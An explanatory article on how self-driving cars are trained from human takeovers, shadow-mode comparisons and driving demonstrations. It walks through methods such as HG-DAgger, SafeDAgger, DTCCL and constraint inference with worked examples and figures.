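# Teaching self-driving cars which actions are unacceptable, from human corrections and demonstrations on the road

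## What happens when a driver corrects a self-driving car?

When a supervising driver takes the wheel from a self-driving system, the car's computer records what the system was about to do and what the driver did instead. Engineers can use the difference to retrain the system. Carmakers and researchers collect these records from cars on public roads, both to make the cars more capable and to teach them which actions people will not accept.

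*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. A sanitation worker enters the car's path, and the car does not move over far enough. Suppose the driver reacts two seconds after the worker comes into view.

At zero seconds, the car's seven cameras and its lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance, detect the worker at the edge of the road. A trained model called the *policy* turns the sensor data into a driving action. Ten times a second, it produces and scores 32 candidate paths, each made up of 60 points covering the next six seconds. The highest-scoring path becomes the *plan*. The car drives only the first part of it before a new plan replaces it.

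At one second, the worker is moving into the lane. The car's planned path bends left, but not far enough. A passer-by would notice nothing wrong yet, because the car has not reached the faulty part of the path.

At two seconds the driver steers further left and brakes. This is the *takeover*, which engineers also call an intervention or a disengagement. The driver's control inputs from then on are the *correction*, here a wider swing at lower speed. By five seconds the car is safely past the worker, the driver switches the system back on, and the policy resumes control.

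The car saves the sensor readings, the policy's plans and the driver's response from 30 seconds before the takeover to 30 seconds after it. Engineers can then attach *labels*, which mark a recorded action as one the policy should be trained to favour or avoid. The obvious choice is to label the car's cramped path "avoid" and the driver's wide one "favour". If the same person had driven the whole street by hand, the recording would be a *demonstration* and would contain no cramped path to label.

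### Who is driving, and who is responsible

In supervised driving, the driver enters a destination and starts the system, which then steers, accelerates, brakes, chooses lanes and handles intersections. The driver must keep watching the road and take over at once if the car hesitates or behaves unexpectedly (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*).

The industry sorts such systems into six levels, defined in the engineering body SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). *Levels of Automation*, from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes how the driver and the car divide the work at each level. At Level 0 the driver is fully responsible, and the car offers at most warnings or momentary emergency action. Level 1 adds continuous help with either steering or speed, and Level 2 adds continuous help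 with both at once. At both levels the driver must monitor the road and remains fully responsible. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but the driver must be available to take over on request. At Level 4 the system is fully responsible within a limited service area, and the people in the car are only passengers. Level 5 extends that to all roads and conditions. The levels describe the role that the design assigns to a person, whatever the person actually does. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver.

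Ordinary motorists make large numbers of corrections in Level 2 cars. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, even though some owners hardly drive without it, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). Tesla now sells the system in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving, after Germany called the old name misleading, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. Mercedes-Benz is opening early access to a rival system in some Californian cities in December 2026, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*.

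All of this depends on the driver paying attention. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, observed that the drivers who most need such a system may be the least able to supervise it. This is mainly a safety concern, but it also affects training, because an inattentive driver teaches the car poorly.

### Why engineers want examples of what not to do

For about two decades, most developers built self-driving cars as a chain of separate programs that in turn recognised objects, predicted their movements, chose a path and worked the controls. Engineers wrote many of the rules by hand. Nebot and Berrio Perez explain that this ran into difficulty because the range of possible traffic situations is effectively unbounded, and engineers could spend years adding rules for rare cases that people handle by intuition.

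How much room the car should give the sanitation worker depends on the car's speed, whether the worker has seen it, and what is coming the other way. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports a post in which Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI and Autopilot software, gave similar examples, including whether to drive around a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. A flat rule against crossing the centre line would forbid some manoeuvres that most drivers think sensible. Elluswamy calls such choices "mini-trolley problems" and argues that a system trained on human driving also learns human values. That is true only to the extent that the recorded drivers chose well, and some did not.

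The main way to learn from such recordings is *imitation learning*, which trains a policy to reproduce recorded human actions. Engineers give the policy what the car sensed at a given moment, compare its output with what the human did next, and adjust the numbers inside the model to shrink the gap. They repeat this for a huge number of moments. Nobody has to explain why the human slowed down, but the method rewards only resemblance to the human's actions. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, list the consequences: demonstrations are expensive and sometimes contain poor driving, dangerous events are rare in them, and a policy that strays slightly from the human's path can reach situations no demonstrator encountered. They consider imitation a strong start for normal driving but insufficient by itself for safety over long stretches.

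In *reinforcement learning*, the policy acts, a formula gives the result a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. The formula might add points for progress and subtract them for a collision or harsh braking. A policy can therefore find good actions that no human demonstrated. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common two-stage approach in which imitation produces a competent baseline and reinforcement learning then improves it on rare, dangerous cases. But reinforcement learning often needs millions of interactions, and a policy that experiments freely on a public road will hit something, so much of this work happens in simulators. As Xu and colleagues point out, the formula also has to combine safety, comfort, legality and progress into one number, so engineers must decide how to trade them off, and the car will drive badly if they weight them badly.

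Developers can avoid some of that labour by using takeovers. A takeover identifies an action that a person refused in a situation the policy itself had got into, and no one needs to have foreseen the case. Nebot and Berrio Perez count takeovers among the "weak supervision signals" that developers can use at scale without paying people to annotate every frame. The signal is weak because the driver steers or brakes without giving a reason.

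### From ALVINN to systems that plan a path

Learning to drive from examples predates most of the technology now used for it. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, described a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. It used a camera image of 30 by 32 points and readings from a laser range finder to choose among 45 directions of travel. This first version learned from 1,200 artificial road images rather than from a human driver, because Pomerleau thought it too laborious to collect enough real images. It then followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunshine, at half a metre per second. A neighbouring group's hand-designed software drove the same course twice as fast. However, ALVINN trained in half an hour, while the university's researchers had needed many months of tuning to reach a similar standard with conventional methods.

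Soon afterwards, Pomerleau introduced a human teacher in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, presented in 1990. A person drove the van at about four miles per hour while the network received each camera image and the person's steering direction. After about five minutes, the network could drive by itself at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* gives a fuller account.

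Pomerleau foresaw a problem in the 1989 report. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the network gets no examples of how to return there. Pomerleau used software to create them. It shifted every image sideways in quarter-metre steps, seven to the left and seven to the right, as if the van had wandered off centre, and then used geometry to calculate the steering that would return it. This works for a van that has drifted half a metre on an empty road. Geometry alone cannot supply the right response when the car has already come too close to a pedestrian, because that response depends on a judgement about the pedestrian.

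Later systems kept the basic scheme but used larger networks. In 2016 the chip company NVIDIA showed that a much deeper network, PilotNet, could steer a car on real roads after training on human demonstrations. At a junction, the same view may call for a left turn, a right turn or neither, so researchers began to give the policy a navigation command as well. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the next change, from networks that output steering to networks that output a path. In 2024, version 12 of Tesla's consumer system replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a neural network.

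People call these systems "end-to-end" because training shapes every step from sensor data to driving. The term once implied a single undivided network, but Guan and colleagues also apply it to systems that detect objects or draw maps along the way, as long as developers train those parts around the final plan. The Chinese system in the opening example is one of these. It has about 140 million adjustable numbers, compared with roughly 5,000 connections in the version of ALVINN that learned from a human.

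For corrections, the change in the model's output matters more than the change in its size. A steering direction covers only an instant, while a six-second path shows where the car was heading, so engineers can compare it with the path the driver took.

### What a correction adds to a demonstration

A demonstration shows only what a person does. If a driver passes the sanitation worker with a metre and a half to spare, that gap was presumably acceptable, but the recording doesn't show whether a metre would have been too. Usually more than one action is acceptable, and the recording doesn't include the actions the driver avoided. A correction does include an action the driver rejected, because they watched the car begin it and refused to let it continue.

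Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, put this distinction into a formula. Their method adapts DAgger, an earlier algorithm that gathers human answers for situations the learning policy has got itself into. The policy drives until the human expert thinks it unsafe; the expert then takes control, and keeps it until the car is back in a safe position. Kelly and colleagues write *P* for the "permitted set", meaning all the situations that the expert judges safe, and define a switch *g*(*x*) that equals 0 when the situation *x* is in *P* and 1 when it is not. The car's action at any moment is then

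*g*(*x*) × (the human's action) + (1 − *g*(*x*)) × (the policy's action).

So whenever *g* is 0 the policy drives, and whenever it is 1 the human does. In a demonstration the human drives throughout, and the recording contains no such switch. In a correction the moment when *g* jumps from 0 to 1 is information in itself, quite apart from the steering that follows. (In shadow mode, where a person drives while the system plans without controlling the car, engineers can see that the two differed, but the driver never refused anything.)

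A correction does not show exactly what the driver refused, because the driver normally cannot see all six seconds of the car's plan. The driver sees how the car has moved so far and guesses the rest. The policy also replans ten times a second, so the car might have swung wider a moment later without the correction. For these reasons, Ren and colleagues do not label the unexecuted plans as worse than what the driver did.

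The driver's reason for taking over is also uncertain. In their raw logs, 35.8 percent of takeovers concerned navigation, 33.5 percent lane changes, and only 22.3 percent obstacle avoidance. A driver who takes the wheel because the car is about to miss a turn has rejected its action without finding it dangerous. Other takeovers are not caused by the car's driving policy. *DRARL* (2025), a training method that its developers evaluated on takeovers from real robotaxis, first checks for a policy-related reason and excludes the case if there is none.

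Even the takeover beside the sanitation worker can be interpreted in several ways. Perhaps the planned path would have hit the worker, or perhaps it was safe but closer than a considerate driver would go. Or perhaps the driver had only just looked up, and a good driver would have slowed two seconds earlier, in which case the correction is a poor example to copy. An engineer would label the same minute of data differently in each case, so every method for learning from drivers has to work out, or assume, what can be inferred when a human acts differently from the car's plan.

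## How does comparing the car's plan with the human's action produce labels?

To produce a label, a computer compares the path the policy planned with the path the car took over the same few seconds while a person was driving. It aligns the two paths in time, measures the distance between them, and marks a disagreement if the distance exceeds a limit set by an engineer. Calculating the distance is easier than choosing the limit or deciding whether a large distance means the plan was wrong.

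### Lining up the plan and the driver

For example, a car might be travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour) as a pedestrian walks towards the kerb ahead. The policy plans to hold that speed, but the driver brakes at 4 metres per second squared.

The computer saves the plan as a list of positions, each with a time. In the production cars that Ren and colleagues studied, the positions are a tenth of a second apart, so the tenth is the car's planned position one second ahead. The computer also saves what the driver did. It can log the pedals and the steering wheel, but the path the car took is easiest to compare with the plan, because the plan consists of positions.

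Next, the computer matches each planned point with the car's recorded position at the same instant. Both paths need the same starting point and axes, so Ren and colleagues express the recorded path relative to where the car was when the policy made the plan. The clocks have to agree closely, because at 15 metres per second an error of 0.2 seconds would put a three-metre gap between two identical paths.

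For the car and the pedestrian, the comparison comes out as follows.

| Time after the plan | Planned distance | Distance with the driver braking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 7.5 m | 7 m | 0.5 m |
| 1 s | 15 m | 13 m | 2 m |
| 1.5 s | 22.5 m | 18 m | 4.5 m |
| 2 s | 30 m | 22 m | 8 m |

The usual way to reduce these gaps to one number is the *average displacement error*, or ADE, which is the mean straight-line distance between matched points. If *p̂ₖ* is the planned position at point *k*, *pₖ* is the recorded position, and there are *T* points, then

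ADE = (1/*T*) × the sum of ‖*p̂ₖ* − *pₖ*‖ over all *T* points.

The average distance between the two paths is (0.5 + 2 + 4.5 + 8) / 4 = 3.75 metres. If the threshold is 2 metres, the computer stores the moment as a disagreement, along with the sensor data and both paths. Engineers who trust the driver can then label the braking "favour" and the steady speed "avoid", but the distance alone does not show which action was better.

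The mean gap for the same driving depends on how many points the computer compares and how long the comparison lasts. With 20 points instead of four, the mean over the two seconds drops to 2.87 metres. If the comparison stops after one second, the mean of the first two gaps is only 1.25 metres, and the computer flags nothing.

Ren and colleagues note that for any plan made less than six seconds before a takeover, the recorded path begins with the system's driving and ends with the human's. Suppose the policy planned to hold its speed for four seconds, and the driver took over and braked after two. The first four gaps are zero because the car was still following the policy's plan. The mean over all eight points is therefore 1.875 metres, just under the threshold, although the driver braked as hard as before.

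A *steering difference* is simpler to compute. It is the steering angle the policy planned minus the angle the driver used. But in this example the car and the driver both go straight ahead, so the difference is zero, and comparing only steering would miss the braking.

### Where to set the threshold

One way to choose a threshold is to find the value that best predicts whether a driver will take over. *Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) did this with steering, but compared two machines rather than a machine and a person. Tesla's first-generation Autopilot drove while a separate neural network proposed steering angles from video of the road ahead. The researchers capped each angle at 10 degrees to either side, rescaled it to run from −1 to 1, and added up the differences between the two systems' angles over 30 video frames, or one second. They counted a total above 10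 as a disagreement, which is an average difference of about 3.3 degrees.

Their data came from 420 hours of automated driving in 16 Teslas, with 6,500 takeovers. The measure predicted whether a takeover would come within five seconds with 90.4 percent accuracy. That is a strong result for such a crude calculation, but they tested it on equal numbers of ordinary moments and moments just before takeovers. In the full 420 hours, the five seconds before each takeover make up only about 2 percent of the time. If the measure is wrong about a tenth of the time on both kinds of moment, it will produce roughly five false alarms for every correct prediction of a takeover. That would be acceptable for choosing which recordings to review, but a poor basis for labelling every flagged action "avoid".

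A threshold also has to suit the length of the plan, because errors grow with time. *HERMES* (2026) lists results for three earlier driving models on rare and difficult scenes from the robotaxi company Waymo. The models' ADE was between 1.6 and 1.9 metres over three seconds, and between 3.6 and 4.1 metres over five. A limit of 2 metres would therefore pass a typical three-second plan from these models and flag a typical five-second one. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which introduces another dataset, found that displacement errors roughly doubled between three and five seconds for every model. Part of that increase arose because most of the models predicted only three seconds and the researchers extended their paths.

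ADE counts a two-metre difference the same in any direction unless engineers measure differences along the road and sideways separately. At 15 metres per second, a car covers two metres along the road in about an eighth of a second, but two metres sideways can put it in another lane.

Engineers can also label paths without a threshold. Ren and colleagues take a large set of candidate paths for the same scene and mark the one with the smallest ADE to the recorded path as the best match. This always yields a label, but the best match may still be far from the recorded path, and the labels are only as good as the recorded driving.

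### When both actions are fine

Suppose the car catches up with a tractor on a country road, with a clear view and nothing coming the other way. The policy plans to slow down at 2 metres per second squared and wait. The driver speeds up at 2 metres per second squared and overtakes. The gaps between the planned and actual positions along the road are again 0.5, 2, 4.5 and 8 metres, and changing lanes makes them slightly larger. The computer stores the same disagreement as it did for the pedestrian, although most passengers would accept either action.

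A 2-metre threshold can also cause the opposite error. Two paths half a metre apart would count as the same, even if one passes a cyclist and the other hits the cyclist.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Waymo's dataset of difficult scenes, criticises ADE for comparing a plan with a single recorded path when several may be reasonable. For some of the scenes, expert raters scored three five-second paths from 0 to 10, and the researchers made sure that at least one path scored above 6. A plan can then do well by resembling a path the raters liked, even if the recorded driver did something else. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* uses a different score, for which the researchers themselves annotated each scene with at least three reference manoeuvres, covering the recorded path and scored alternatives. Under either scheme, waiting behind the tractor could count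 as acceptable. But people have to score every scene by hand, and using drivers' behaviour was attractive partly because it avoided that work.

Comparing kinds of action takes less work than comparing distances. *DriveAction* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a test for driving models, built from recordings that test users of production cars made in 148 Chinese cities. It reduces each driver's action to a category such as "lane change left", "decelerate" or "bypass right". These categories ignore small differences in position but still separate overtaking from waiting. Reviewers checked the drivers' actions by hand and threw out accidental steering, sudden stops with no obstacle and illegal moves such as crossing a solid line. A fully automatic comparison would have stored those as examples of what the car should do.

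There is also some evidence that closeness to a human path is a poor guide to how well a policy drives. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for seven policies. They compared each policy's displacement error, measured against recorded driving, with its score in a *closed-loop test* in the CARLA driving simulator, where the policy's own actions determine what it meets next. Policies with smaller errors tended to drive somewhat better (rank correlation −0.36), but with only seven policies this could easily be chance (*p* = 0.43). The policy with the smallest error, 0.73 metres, had the second-worst driving score, while the policy with the best score had an error of 0.92 metres.

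A different measure, which checks whether the planned path would hit anything, leave the road or fail to make progress, did much better. Its correlation with closed-loop driving was 0.90 across eight policies. Eight is a small sample, and the ranking had exceptions, including a very cautious policy that lost points in the simulator for driving too slowly. Even so, the contrast suggests that engineers should check what would happen if the car followed a plan before they label the plan by its distance from a human path.

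### What each event can support

How much an engineer can infer depends on who was driving and whether anyone stepped in.

| Event | What it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover in supervised driving | The driver rejected something about the car's behaviour. The driving just before is a candidate for "avoid", and the correction for "favour". | The driver may have wanted another route, reacted late or, as *DRARL* puts it, intervened "casually". |
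| No takeover in supervised driving | The driver tolerated what the car did. This is weak evidence for "favour". | The driver may not have been paying attention, or may have disliked the action but not enough to intervene. |
| Agreement in shadow mode | The policy planned roughly what a person did. This supports "favour" if the person drove well. | Both may be wrong, for instance by speeding. Most agreement comes from easy stretches of road. |
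| Disagreement in shadow mode | The person did something else. The moment is worth saving and examining. | Both actions may be fine, or the policy's may be better. Nobody rejected the plan. |

Supervised driving without a takeover is by far the most common of these events, and developers train on it. Ren and colleagues use normal automated driving as an example to follow, alongside what drivers did after taking over. Including normal driving makes sense when the policy is already competent, because without it the training data would consist almost entirely of the policy's failures. But if a driver overlooks a mistake, it can end up among the good examples.

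Disagreement in shadow mode is the weakest basis for a label. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) classes shadow mode as one kind of trigger for saving data, set off when observed behaviour differs from expected behaviour. Other triggers respond to fixed rules, such as a sharp change in a sensor reading, or to recognisable content, such as a particular object in view. On this reading, a disagreement is only a reason to keep a recording. The paper adds that such triggers respond to each moment separately, so a car may keep saving the same awkward junction after the developers have enough examples of it.

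### Why shadow mode never shows where the plan would have led

Developers like shadow mode because it lets them test a policy in real traffic without giving it control of the car. Wang's 2021 doctoral thesis from Darmstadt, *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, describes a virtual automated car that runs alongside the real one. It receives the real car's sensor data but has no connection to its steering or brakes. A person or an older automated system drives the real car and makes decisions independently of the virtual one.

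Once the two cars separate, the real car's cameras no longer show the view from the virtual car's position. In the pedestrian example, the virtual car should be 8 metres ahead of the real one after two seconds. Wang's method recalculates where the detected objects would be relative to the virtual car. It also limits each virtual car's lifetime and regularly starts a new one, which keeps the two cars from drifting too far apart.

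This corrects the geometry but not the behaviour of other people. Perhaps the pedestrian stepped into the road because the car was braking. If the car had held its speed, the pedestrian might have waited on the kerb, and the policy's plan would have been safe, or the pedestrian might have stepped out anyway. Engineers cannot work out which from the recording, because it contains only what happened in front of a braking car. After a takeover, by contrast, they can at least examine the part of the car's action that took place before the driver stopped it.

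Shadow mode also hides errors that build up. Guan and colleagues point out that a comparison with recorded driving covers only situations that the expert's driving led to. For example, a policy might always steer a few centimetres too far to the right. In shadow mode, every new plan starts from where the human has put the car, so the error doesn't accumulate. When the policy drives by itself, each plan starts from the result of the last one, and the car may end up on the kerb.

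Some researchers reverse this arrangement. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), the policy under training drives while an expert policy runs in shadow mode and takes over as soon as one of several failure conditions is met. *TakeAD* (2025) also collects expert takeovers, using its own trigger rules. The policy then encounters the results of its own actions, up to the takeover. But the experts in both projects are programs and the roads are simulated, so the takeovers involve no human judgement about what is acceptable.

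### SafeDAgger: predicting a disagreement in advance

A person cannot keep supplying actions to compare with the car's plan while the car drives itself, because someone who turns a steering wheel that has no effect on the car soon steers badly and gets tired. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) proposed training a second network to predict when the policy and the driver would disagree, so that the system could ask for help only then. Their method, SafeDAgger, extends the DAgger algorithm.

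Write *x* for the camera image, *π*(*x*) for the policy's action and *π*\*(*x*) for that of the *reference driver*, whom the policy is supposed to imitate. Zhang and Cho define the deviation as

*ε* = ‖*π*(*x*) − *π*\*(*x*)‖².

A situation is labeled "unsafe" if *ε* is greater than a threshold *τ*, and "safe" otherwise. The second network, called the safety policy, learns to predict this label. It takes the features that the driving network has already extracted from the image and outputs the probability that the situation is safe. Once trained, it works without the reference driver's answer.

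Training then goes round in a loop:

1. The reference driver drives, and the policy learns to imitate the recordings. The safety network learns from the labels.
2. The policy drives for as long as the safety network predicts "safe". When the prediction changes to "unsafe", the reference driver takes control.
3. The system keeps only the situations with an "unsafe" prediction, together with what the reference driver did in them.
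4. Both networks train again on the enlarged collection, and the loop returns to step 2.

Here the safety network determines when control switches, whereas in HG-DAgger a human expert decides when to take over. Zhang and Cho argue that the network's task should be easier than driving because it might only have to distinguish a crowded road from an empty one.

The tests used TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with a program that followed fixed rules as the reference driver. The program received the exact position and speed of every car, whereas the policy received only a small camera image. Seven tracks were used for training and three for testing, with 40 other cars on each training track. The policy controlled both steering and braking, but the method measured deviation only in steering, so it would have labelled the example of the car and the pedestrian "safe".

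Zhang and Cho set *τ* at 0.0025, which corresponds to a steering difference of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1 because the deviation is squared. They chose that value so that roughly a fifth of the initial examples would count as unsafe. So "unsafe" here means that the policy's steering was among the fifth that differed most from the program's, not that a crash was likely. However, the situations that the network rated as risky tended to involve other cars or sharp bends.

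After the initial imitation stage, the policy could not drive reliably by itself. When the safety network could hand control to the reference program, the car completed the test without leaving the track, and the reference program drove only 7.11 percent of the time on empty tracks and 10.81 percent in traffic. After three rounds of the loop, which added 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 examples, the policy completed every lap alone. Zhang and Cho also trained a policy with ordinary DAgger on the same number of examples, drawn at random from up to 390,000 per round, and it improved more slowly. Adding more demonstrations without either method did not solve the problem. A person would need at least one second of warning to take over, and the results were similar in a further run where the safety network predicted deviations that far ahead.

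The experiment shows that disagreements are a more efficient source of training examples than randomly chosen moments, at least when the reference driver is consistent. A perfect result means up to three laps on each of three simulated tracks. The reference driver was a program that gives the same answer every time. Two people behind the tractor might respond differently, and a safety network trained on both would have no consistent disagreement to predict.

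### DTCCL: disagreement plus a takeover

Zhang and Cho's labels require no takeover by a person. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DTCCL*, start from real ones, which safety drivers made in self-driving buses on fixed urban routes. Their definition of disengagement data has two conditions. The driver took over at time *t*, and the driver's action differed from the one the policy would have chosen in the same situation:

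*aₜ* ≠ *π*(*sₜ*).

The definition includes no threshold, and two steering angles recorded to several decimal places will almost never be identical, so in practice nearly any takeover meets it. Yang and colleagues added filters to make the selection more reliable. The system must have driven for 30 consecutive frames and the human for the next 20, which rules out a brief touch of the controls. The researchers then reconstructed every event in a simulator and let the original policy drive through it again. Many of the takeovers turned out to be casual and unrelated to the policy, so they kept only the 756 cases in which it consistently failed. The replay estimates where the car's own plan would have led, but its accuracy depends on the simulation.

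The cases include both too little caution and too much. In one, the policy had detected a red light but planned to drive on. In another, it left so much room while overtaking a slow vehicle that the bus came dangerously close to a guardrail.

Since 756 cases are few for training, software made variations of each. For safe versions, it shifted the bus slightly in the moments before the takeover and checked that the bus still avoided collisions, stayed on the road and made no violent movements. It also removed vehicles that didn't affect the decision. For unsafe versions, it put a slow vehicle in the way, removed important vehicles or pushed the bus towards a collision. So the "unsafe" labels come from rules that the researchers wrote, and the drivers' takeovers only indicated where to apply them. Some of the rules are debatable. For example, removing the vehicle ahead counts as an unsafe variation,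 although an empty lane is usually safer.

The training method is *contrastive learning*. The network turns each scene into a list of numbers, and training moves the original closer to its safe version and further from its unsafe one. If *u* is the similarity between the original and the safe version, *v* is the similarity between the original and the unsafe version, and *c* is a constant, the quantity to minimise is

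−log [ *e*^(*u*/*c*) / (*e*^(*u*/*c*) + *e*^(*v*/*c*)) ],

which shrinks as *u* rises above *v*. At the same time, the policy learns to imitate the driver's correction in the original and safe versions. It does not imitate anything in the unsafe versions, because the recorded response no longer fits the altered scene. A third term in the formula discourages large departures from the old policy.

Yang and colleagues tested the result in closed-loop simulation on more than 2,500 scenes from logged bus takeovers. They do not say whether these scenes included the 756 training cases. The overall score combines safety, comfort, speed and progress.

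| Policy | Overall score | Collision score | Time-to-collision score | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.56 | 94.61 | 42.87 | 41.08 | 61.28 |
| Retrained directly on corrections | 51.53 | 94.49 | 60.04 | 44.50 | 60.88 |
| Retrained with safe variations | 51.23 | 94.05 | 60.72 | 37.74 | 61.00 |
| Full method | 69.66 | 96.48 | 85.67 | 75.42 | 58.70 |

Higher scores are better on every measure. Yang and colleagues report a 48.6 percent improvement, in one place over direct retraining and in another over the original policy, but their scores work out to improvements of 35 percent and 56 percent respectively. Both gains are large, and they seem to come from the contrast between safe and unsafe scenes, because adding the safe variations alone did not help. Most of the improvement is in progress and in the time margin to other vehicles. The collision score was already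 high and rose by less than two points.

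## Can demonstrations alone show which actions are unacceptable?

Demonstrations alone can show only some of the actions that are unacceptable. They contain almost nothing but acceptable driving, so engineers have to infer what is unacceptable from what drivers don't do. This works when drivers avoid something they had an obvious reason to do. In other cases, engineers need examples of unacceptable driving from another source, and researchers often use software to generate examples and grade them against written rules.

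### Why an action might be missing

Counting the actions in recorded demonstrations does not show which missing actions are unacceptable, because an action can be missing for other reasons. Suppose 20 drivers leave a supermarket car park and want to go left. A solid line runs down the middle of the road, so all 20 turn right, drive to a roundabout and come back. None of them crosses the line, reverses to the roundabout or pulls over for an ambulance. Crossing the line is illegal, reversing to the roundabout is pointless, and no ambulance came by.

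A policy that avoided every action missing from the recordings would rule out a lot of good driving. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) took human paths from about 103,000 recorded scenes and smoothly bent or stretched them to produce alternatives. A simulator graded each alternative for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Of these alternatives, 49 percent received full marks and 34 percent received zero. These shares partly reflect the search, which concentrated on paths similar to those that had already scored well. Still, many of the paths the driver didn't take would have been fine, and many others would have ended in a collision or off the road.

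### Inferring a prohibition from a detour

The drivers leaving the car park do give one thing away, because they all took a longer route than they needed to. *Constraint inference* uses such detours to work out what people treat as off limits. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out a way to do it:

1. Write down the drivers' goal as a numerical reward, for example a higher reward for a shorter trip.
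2. Predict how often drivers would choose each path if nothing were off limits.
3. Find the prohibition that would rule out the largest share of the predicted driving without ruling out anything the drivers did.
4. Add that prohibition, predict again, and repeat until another one barely improves the match between prediction and recordings.

The prediction allows for some human inconsistency. If *R*(*ξ*) is the reward for a path *ξ*, drivers choose that path with a probability proportional to *e*^*R*(*ξ*), so they usually take good paths and occasionally take poor ones. For a set of prohibitions *C* and *N* recorded paths, the probability of the recordings is

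*P*(recordings | *C*) = [*e*^*R*(*ξ*₁) × … × *e*^*R*(*ξ*_N)] / *Z*(*C*)^*N*

if none of the recorded paths breaks a prohibition, and zero if any of them does. *Z*(*C*) is the sum of *e*^*R*(*ξ*) over all the paths that *C* still allows. Each new prohibition removes paths from that sum, which makes *Z*(*C*) smaller and the recordings more probable. The effect is largest when the removed paths are ones that drivers should have found attractive.

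Suppose the model gives each driver a 60 percent chance of taking the shortcut over the line if nothing forbids it. The probability that all 20 would avoid it is then 0.4²⁰, or about 1 in 91 million. Adding a prohibition on crossing the line shrinks *Z* by 60 percent, which makes the recordings 91 million times more probable. But if the roundabout is so close that crossing the line saves almost nothing, the model might give the shortcut only a 2 percent chance. All 20 drivers would then avoid it with a probability of 0.98²⁰, or 0.67, and the prohibition would make the recordings only 1.5 times more probable. Evidence as strong as 20 drivers provide when the shortcut is tempting would then require about 900 drivers.

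The formula also assumes the drivers act independently. If all 20 were following the same navigation app, they would provide little more evidence than one driver.

An algorithm with no limit on prohibitions would forbid everything that nobody did, because each added prohibition that the recorded paths don't violate improves the fit or leaves it unchanged. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering one simple prohibition at a time and stopping early. In a test on a grid of 81 squares, with 100 simulated demonstrations, their algorithm identified several of the true prohibitions but missed one on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom right corner, so the demonstrations would rarely have included that move even if it had been allowed.

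They also tested the algorithm on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. It had learned people's normal routes from recordings made without the obstacle. It correctly inferred that something was in the middle of the room, but it also marked three empty squares.

### From a grid to a highway

Roads do not divide neatly into squares, so *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list of prohibitions with a neural network that rates any action in any situation from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). In training, a policy first learns to collect as much reward as it can under the current ratings. The network then lowers its ratings for actions the policy takes but the expert doesn't, and the two steps repeat. An extra term in the formula pushes the ratings towards 1, so that the network forbids no more than necessary.

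Learned prohibitions can forbid too much. Anwar and colleagues took prohibitions learned from one simulated robot and applied them to two others. When the prohibitions came from two simpler methods, the new robots broke no rules but did their tasks worse than robots that had learned no rules. A self-driving car with the same fault would be very safe but would make little progress on the road.

In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested whether methods could infer limits on highway driving from demonstrations. They turned recordings of traffic on German highways into 3,041 scenarios, in which a simulated car drives among the recorded vehicles. The limit to be inferred was either a maximum speed of 40 metres per second (144 km/h) or a minimum gap of 20 metres to other vehicles. The demonstrations came from programs trained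 with these limits rather than from the recorded drivers, because nobody knows exactly which limits human drivers observe, so the inferred limits could not have been checked.

The results were poor even under these favourable conditions. Policies trained with Liu and colleagues' method broke the speed limit in 24 percent of test runs and the gap limit in 31 percent. The version based on the work of Anwar and colleagues had rates of 31 and 41 percent. Another method had lower rates, 14 and 19 percent, but its policies drove so badly that their average reward was −19.3 in the speed test and −17.0 in the gap test, compared with −0.9 and 4.6 for Liu and colleagues' method.

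Some of the violations may have been unavoidable. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that on the same task even an expert program trained with the true limits could not avoid every violation. A vehicle that cuts in can reduce the gap to less than 20 metres, and the car behind cannot prevent it.

### What has to be true of the drivers

The inference about the solid line depends on the 60 percent figure, which comes from an assumption about what drivers want. Liu and colleagues note that different combinations of rewards and prohibitions can explain the same behaviour, which is why these methods generally take the reward as known. The recordings would look the same if the 20 drivers disliked turning left across heavy traffic and would have gone to the roundabout even without the line. A model that rewards only short trips would treat this dislike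 as a prohibition, and the car would refuse the same left turn on an empty road. If the engineer added waiting time to the reward, the predicted chance of a left turn might fall to 2 percent, and the evidence for a prohibition would disappear.

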